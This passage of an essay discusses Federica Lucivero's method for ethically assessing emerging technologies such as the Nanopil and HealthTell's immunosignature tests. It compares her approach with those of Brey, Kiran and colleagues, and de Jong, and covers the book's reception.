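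The change of plan removes most of what troubled Nya and Mr Watson, because a urine sample requires no laxative or belt. Mr Smit's problem persists, since any screening programme can lose a result and somebody has to notice. His vignette depended least on the pill's engineering, so it remains the most relevant.

Researchers have continued to work on swallowable devices, but with more modest tasks. ICT&health's *Detecting stomach problems with a smart robotic pill* (2026) describes SeroTab, a soft tablet, developed by another Twente group, that measures stomach acidity and collects fluid for laboratory analysis. FindATrial's *Smart swallowable pill to measure gut oxidation in colon inflammation and cancer* lists a pilot that Radboud University Medical Center planned with about ten people, to test whether a swallowed sensor can measure oxidation in the gut before and after treatment. Putting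 a sensor in a pill is therefore feasible, but the Nanopil's developers also wanted to fit a DNA test inside.

HealthTell got further as a business. It raised $14 million in 2014 and another $26 million in 2016, when HealthTell (2016) announced that it would begin selling panels of tests for autoimmune diseases such as lupus. ASU News expected a first product by 2017. The company also served pharmaceutical clients and research collaborators from a central laboratory in California, according to AZBio's *HealthTell, Inc. Launches New Pre-Clinical Services Business*. There is no sign that it ever sold the regular home monitoring envisioned for the long term.

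One part of the first scenario came close to happening. In February 2017, LabMedica's *Immunosignaturing Platform Provides Pre-Symptom Diagnostics* (2017) reported that HealthTell and PatientsLikeMe were among the seven core companies of the Digital Life Alliance. The Chinese company iCarbonX had created this alliance, backed by $400 million, to combine biological data with information from patients and use AI to give people a personal health guide. Johnston predicted that reports on disease markers could go directly to patients within five years.

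Lucivero wrote the scenarios to start a discussion, and they shouldn't be credited as a successful forecast. PatientsLikeMe was an obvious partner for anyone who wanted patients to share health data. In her story, the website and the laboratory make a deal and users compare signatures online, whereas in 2017 an investor brought two companies together. Her fictional privacy officials ask whether users are giving up their data in exchange for a free service, and that question is at least as relevant to an alliance the size of the one formed in 2017.

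The valley fever scenario also had some basis in real work. In it, Johnston and John Galgiani, who directed a valley fever centre at the University of Arizona, sought certification for a test. In 2014 the two men, with Woodbury and others, published a study on diagnosing the disease with immunosignatures. ASU News later wrote that HealthTell's test outperformed the best one on the market, but the company chose autoimmune diseases for its first commercial panels.

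Research on immunosignatures continued after the book. *Entropy is a Simple Measure of the Antibody Profile*, a 2017 proof of concept, explored how to follow individuals' health over time, which the long-term vision requires. Stafford, Johnston and colleagues still used a commercial HealthTell chip in *Antibody characterization using immunosignatures* (2020). In 2022, *Scoping review of the applications of peptide microarrays* called for medicine to move from treating symptoms to acting before they appear, much as Johnston had years earlier.

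In 2023, when the fictional Californians start testing themselves every week, Chowdhury and colleagues were working with stored blood samples and chips made at the university. They measured 679 samples from people with one of five infections or none of them, and at first set aside about a fifth of the chips because of uneven binding or defects. They then trained a neural network to predict how strongly antibodies would bind to each peptide, which filtered out some of the noise and classified diseases more accurately.

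## The book among other methods of early ethical assessment, and its reception

Lucivero never says whether anyone should build the Nanopil. She wants her method to give patients, engineers, citizens and policy makers a better basis for deciding for themselves. She calls ethical assessments of emerging technologies "always plural and context specific", so a test that suits one health system may be a poor idea in another.

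Lucivero opens her last chapter with Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about things that could be otherwise. Promises about technology tend to hide that things could be otherwise. As she and her colleagues noted in 2011, people usually take broad promises for granted, so nobody discusses them. An ethicist who asks what would have to be true for a promise to hold gives people something to deliberate about.

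### Ethics without a fixed foundation

Lucivero justifies this modest aim with pragmatism, the American philosophical tradition of Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey. Pragmatists deny that morality rests on a foundation that could never need revision. They treat moral principles as tools that people developed for earlier problems and may have to change for new ones. Her co-author Swierstra had co-edited a 2002 collection that applied this view to technology.

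The principle of autonomy shows what they mean. According to a history Lucivero quotes, the word first described the precarious political status of Italian city-states in the fifteenth century. It featured in religious controversies and in Rousseau's political philosophy before Kant put it at the centre of morality, and it became prominent in medical ethics only in recent decades. An ethicist who asks whether the Nanopil respects autonomy therefore has to say whether she means the freedom Mr Watson enjoyed or the self-reliance Mr Smit's doctor demanded.

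If no principle is beyond revision, the ethicist cannot just check a device against a list of principles. Lucivero turns instead to an ideal of democratic deliberation. In *Scenarios as "Grounded Explorations"*, she wants participants to hear different perspectives, state the assumptions behind how they see a problem, and use moral imagination to explore how a technology might change their moral concepts. In the chapter's epigraph, taken from a 2002 essay, McGee writes that people need to question their basic assumptions only when something disrupts the routine of their experience. This suggests why stories help, since a device still in the laboratory hasn't disrupted anyone's routine, but a story like Mr Watson's can do so in advance.

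Lucivero uses the word "ethicist" for a role that social scientists, bioethics committees or technology developers could also fill. The ethicist interprets the moral content of visions of emerging technologies and creates the conditions for others to judge them. This work is also an intervention in a technology's development. Lucivero cites Erik Fisher's argument that social and moral considerations already influence decisions in the laboratory, so making scientists aware of them could steer a technology in a better direction.

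An ethicist who doesn't give a verdict on a technology can still have a lot of influence, because she chooses the vignettes. All three Nanopil vignettes go badly for the patient. An engineer at the workshop could fairly have asked for a fourth, about a patient whose cancer the pill detected in time.

### Does the method ever say what is right?

Critics can object that this kind of ethics never leads to a conclusion. It can show that Mr Smit's doctor blames him for a missing message, but not whether the doctor is wrong to do so.

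Lucivero replies that the people who deliberate should reach the verdict themselves, and that they will judge better if they know more about the vision they are assessing. They need to know how the device itself would shape behaviour, what different groups expect of it and how morals might change.

This answers the question of authority well, since nobody elected the ethicist. It is weaker on substance, because well-informed people can agree on something bad, especially if those it will harm are excluded from the debate. Lucivero wants the debate to address whether a technology is morally acceptable, which is different from whether people accept it. A pragmatist could reject the outcome of a debate that left out people like Mr Smit because the debate was defective. But she would then be relying on the moral standard that everyone affected deserves a hearing, so the method does depend on a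 view about what is right.

### Brey's forecasts and checklist

Lucivero's method was one of many. In 2018, Reijers and colleagues counted 35 methods for practising ethics in research and innovation, and de Jong reports in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) that none has become dominant. Two of the methods closest to Lucivero's came largely from her own university, Twente. Philip Brey and Peter-Paul Verbeek helped develop them, and she thanks both for their comments on her work.

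Brey's method, set out in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), aims at a verdict. Like Lucivero, Brey starts from uncertainty about how a technology will develop. He wants ethicists to consider the features that almost every version of a technology will share, and also forecasts of particular devices and their uses. People knew early on, for example, that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste however engineers developed it. Discussing only such shared features would be more cautious, but Brey thinks it would leave out too many issues.

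Brey divides the analysis into three levels. The technology level covers a collection of techniques, such as those for manipulating DNA. The artifact level covers the devices and procedures that engineers build with them, and the application level covers ways of using these for particular purposes or in particular settings. For the Nanopil, the levels would be roughly miniaturised DNA detection, the pill, and a screening programme for people over 50. Lucivero's division into artifact, use and valuable effects is similar, but she uses it to analyse a promise, whereas Brey sorts the things that might raise moral issues.

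Brey thinks ethicists can rely on engineers for knowledge of the technology itself. For artifacts and applications, they should use existing forecasts and then consult a wider range of experts, including historians, sociologists and marketing specialists. Even science fiction can supply ideas if somebody checks that they are feasible and plausible. Brey criticised ETICA, an earlier project on information technology, for pooling predictions instead of assessing them independently. Like Lucivero, he therefore wants ethicists to examine promises critically, but he treats this as a step towards a forecast, whereas she treats it as most of the ethicist's work.

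The history of immunosignatures supports Lucivero here, since an ethicist who asked only Johnston about the first chip would have got a different account than one who asked only Woodbury.

Brey's standard of good is a checklist of values under four headings: harms and risks, rights, justice, and well-being and the common good. The ethicist turns each value into conditions that a device may or may not meet. Information privacy, for instance, requires that people control access to information about themselves, so she asks whether the forecast device is likely to leave them that control. She then judges how serious each problem is, how likely it is to matter and how it conflicts with other values. Designers and policy makers can use her conclusions. Brey admits that any checklist is incomplete, and he supplements his with a literature search, stakeholders' values and the ethicist's own moral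 intuitions.

The list includes responsibility and accountability, so a careful analyst could use it to identify Mr Smit's problem, but she would be less likely to foresee that the test might change what people mean by a responsible patient.

Brey's criticism of the techno-ethical scenarios of Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding also applies to Lucivero, who drew on them for her own stories. He objects that the scenarios predict which controversies will arise and how people will settle them, but do not show which issues ought to concern us. The public may overlook a serious problem because a device is too opaque, or argue about a supposed problem that rests on a misunderstanding.

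Lucivero's method can deal with much of this. By studying the device and its script, she found the problem of the missing message, which newspaper readers would hardly have noticed. Checking plausibility also helps eliminate disputes about devices that nobody can build. But when both sides understand the device and still disagree about what is fair, Lucivero's ethicist leaves them to settle the matter themselves, whereas Brey's can argue for an answer.

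### Going along with the technology

Lucivero writes in a note to her first chapter that the approach of Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek is in line with her own. They call it ethical-constructive technology assessment, and they developed it partly in opposition to checklists.

Kiran and colleagues give examples from telecare, in which nurses monitor patients from a distance. Someone using a checklist of possible harms would miss that nurses who cannot see a patient are less able to make hasty judgements based on appearance. They would also treat all users as alike. Some heart patients did not use a mobile heart-rate device at work or on public transport because they feared that its beeps, which the designers had presumably intended to be helpful, would reveal their illness.

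Their view of the future comes from the theory of technological mediation, which holds that devices shape how people perceive the world and act in it. Ultrasound, for example, affects what an unborn child is to us. Users, designers and policy makers can use this theory, together with scenarios, to imagine what a new device might do. This gives the imagination some direction but doesn't test whether the device will work, and their telecare examples come largely from technology that people were already using. Lucivero's first two steps would be a useful addition, because there is little point in asking how a pill will change what it is to be a patient before finding out what the patient has to do to take it.

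Kiran and colleagues agree with Lucivero that there is no fixed standard of good. They argue that nobody can assess a technology from outside, because technologies help shape the criteria by which people judge them. They therefore prefer to speak of "accompaniment", in which ethicists work alongside design and use. The aim is to find out how a technology could play a desirable part in society, rather than to approve or reject it.

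That is a significant difference from Lucivero's approach, despite her note. She doesn't give a verdict either, but she can show that a promise has little support, which is a reason not to fund the research. An ethicist who accompanies a technology has more influence on the details but seems to have accepted that the technology will be developed. Kiran and colleagues do defend the right of individuals not to use it, and point out that refusal can be a considered choice.

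Kiran and colleagues also give users a larger role in judging a technology. They argue that users have a moral obligation to take an active part in deciding what kind of people it makes them. A doctor like Mr Smit's might use this view to shift responsibility onto patients. Kiran and colleagues recognise the danger, and note that this responsibility becomes more problematic when people cannot opt out, for instance because their insurer pays for telecare but not for a visit to the doctor.

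### Reviews and later uses

*NanoEthics*, which had published much of the dispute over speculative ethics, ran a two-page review of the book. In that review, *Ethical Assessment of Emerging Technologies*, Barcaro (2017) found Lucivero's approach "very helpful in coping with the complex technological world to come". The publisher chose this sentence to advertise the book, so it is weak evidence of whether the review had reservations. Little criticism of the book has been published, and the more demanding tests of its ideas come from works on other subjects.

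De Jong's paper, the most interesting of these, distinguishes outcomes-oriented ethics, which assesses a technology's possible consequences, from meaning-oriented ethics, which examines how people give a technology meaning through visions and promises. Applied to AI, the first would cover effects such as deskilling and loss of privacy, while the second would cover the values that drive AI's development and how AI unsettles concepts such as autonomy.

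De Jong's main proposal is that ethicists should choose between these approaches according to how mature a technology is. She uses NASA's nine technology readiness levels, which run from basic research to a product on the market. At levels 1 to 3, too little is known to assess outcomes, so ethicists should study meanings. At levels 4 to 6, they can increasingly do both, and from level 7 they should concentrate on outcomes. She places quantum computing and quantum communication at the lowest levels and quantum sensors considerably higher. She finds that much of the existing debate about quantum computers concerns their effects and has therefore come too early.

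De Jong bases the meaning-oriented side partly on the 2011 article by Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, from which she takes the focus on expectations about feasibility, usability and desirability. But she puts Brey, Kiran and colleagues, and techno-moral scenarios on the outcomes-oriented side. Lucivero's book belongs on both sides because Lucivero first examines expectations and then writes stories about what might happen.

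Lucivero's approach conflicts with de Jong's on timing. The Nanopil was at an early stage when Lucivero studied it, when de Jong would generally have ethicists consider the technology as a whole and leave specific devices and uses until later. By that rule, the vignettes about laxatives and lost messages would be premature. But Lucivero was testing a specific promise. Examining van den Berg's claim that the pill would be friendlier to patients requires asking what they would have to swallow. De Jong's rule seems right for quantum computers, whose uses are still vague, but it works less well when promoters have already described the device, the user and the benefit.

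Other papers make less use of Lucivero's work. *The use of digital twins in healthcare*, which concerns computer models of individual patients, cites Lucivero and her co-authors in a list of six references to show particular interest in assessing emerging technologies. Meanwhile, Brey's method has become part of other methods. Bhalla (2025) combines a later version of it, called ATE+, with ethical impact assessment and futures studies. Brey's checklist and set of levels are easier to build into a larger framework than a long stay in a laboratory, which may partly explain the difference.

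### The values of the assessors

Lucivero returned to the problem in 2019 with Pierre Delvenne and Michiel van Oudheusden. Their paper, *Making the invisible visible*, argues that technology assessment is full of values but that its practitioners seldom reflect on them. This differs from the long-standing criticism that technology assessment has a normative deficit.

Some of these values come in through the design of the exercise. Organisers ask citizens for their moral views but do not invite them to question how experts selected and presented the facts. In some workshops with stakeholders, the discussion was mostly about start-up firms and regulation. In other exercises, lay people talked about the good life, but their conclusions rarely became plans for action. Developers also dismissed concerns that are hard to measure, such as whether a food is natural, as "soft" and less important.

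Lucivero and her co-authors recommend that practitioners open the rules of a debate to discussion and show how participants actually negotiate its terms. They also recommend that practitioners examine their own ideal of good decision-making and stop assuming that deliberation by itself improves decisions. This advice applies to Lucivero's workshops too, since her choice of stories and her decision to invite only developers affected which moral questions could come up.

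In the article, Lucivero and her co-authors also reopen the objection that she had answered in her book by leaving the verdict to democratic debate. Technology assessors are supposed to present many values without preferring any, but evaluating something requires taking a position. They ask, without answering, whether policy makers should have to decide from a report that only sets out the different views, or whether the assessors should also say which views they consider better for society.
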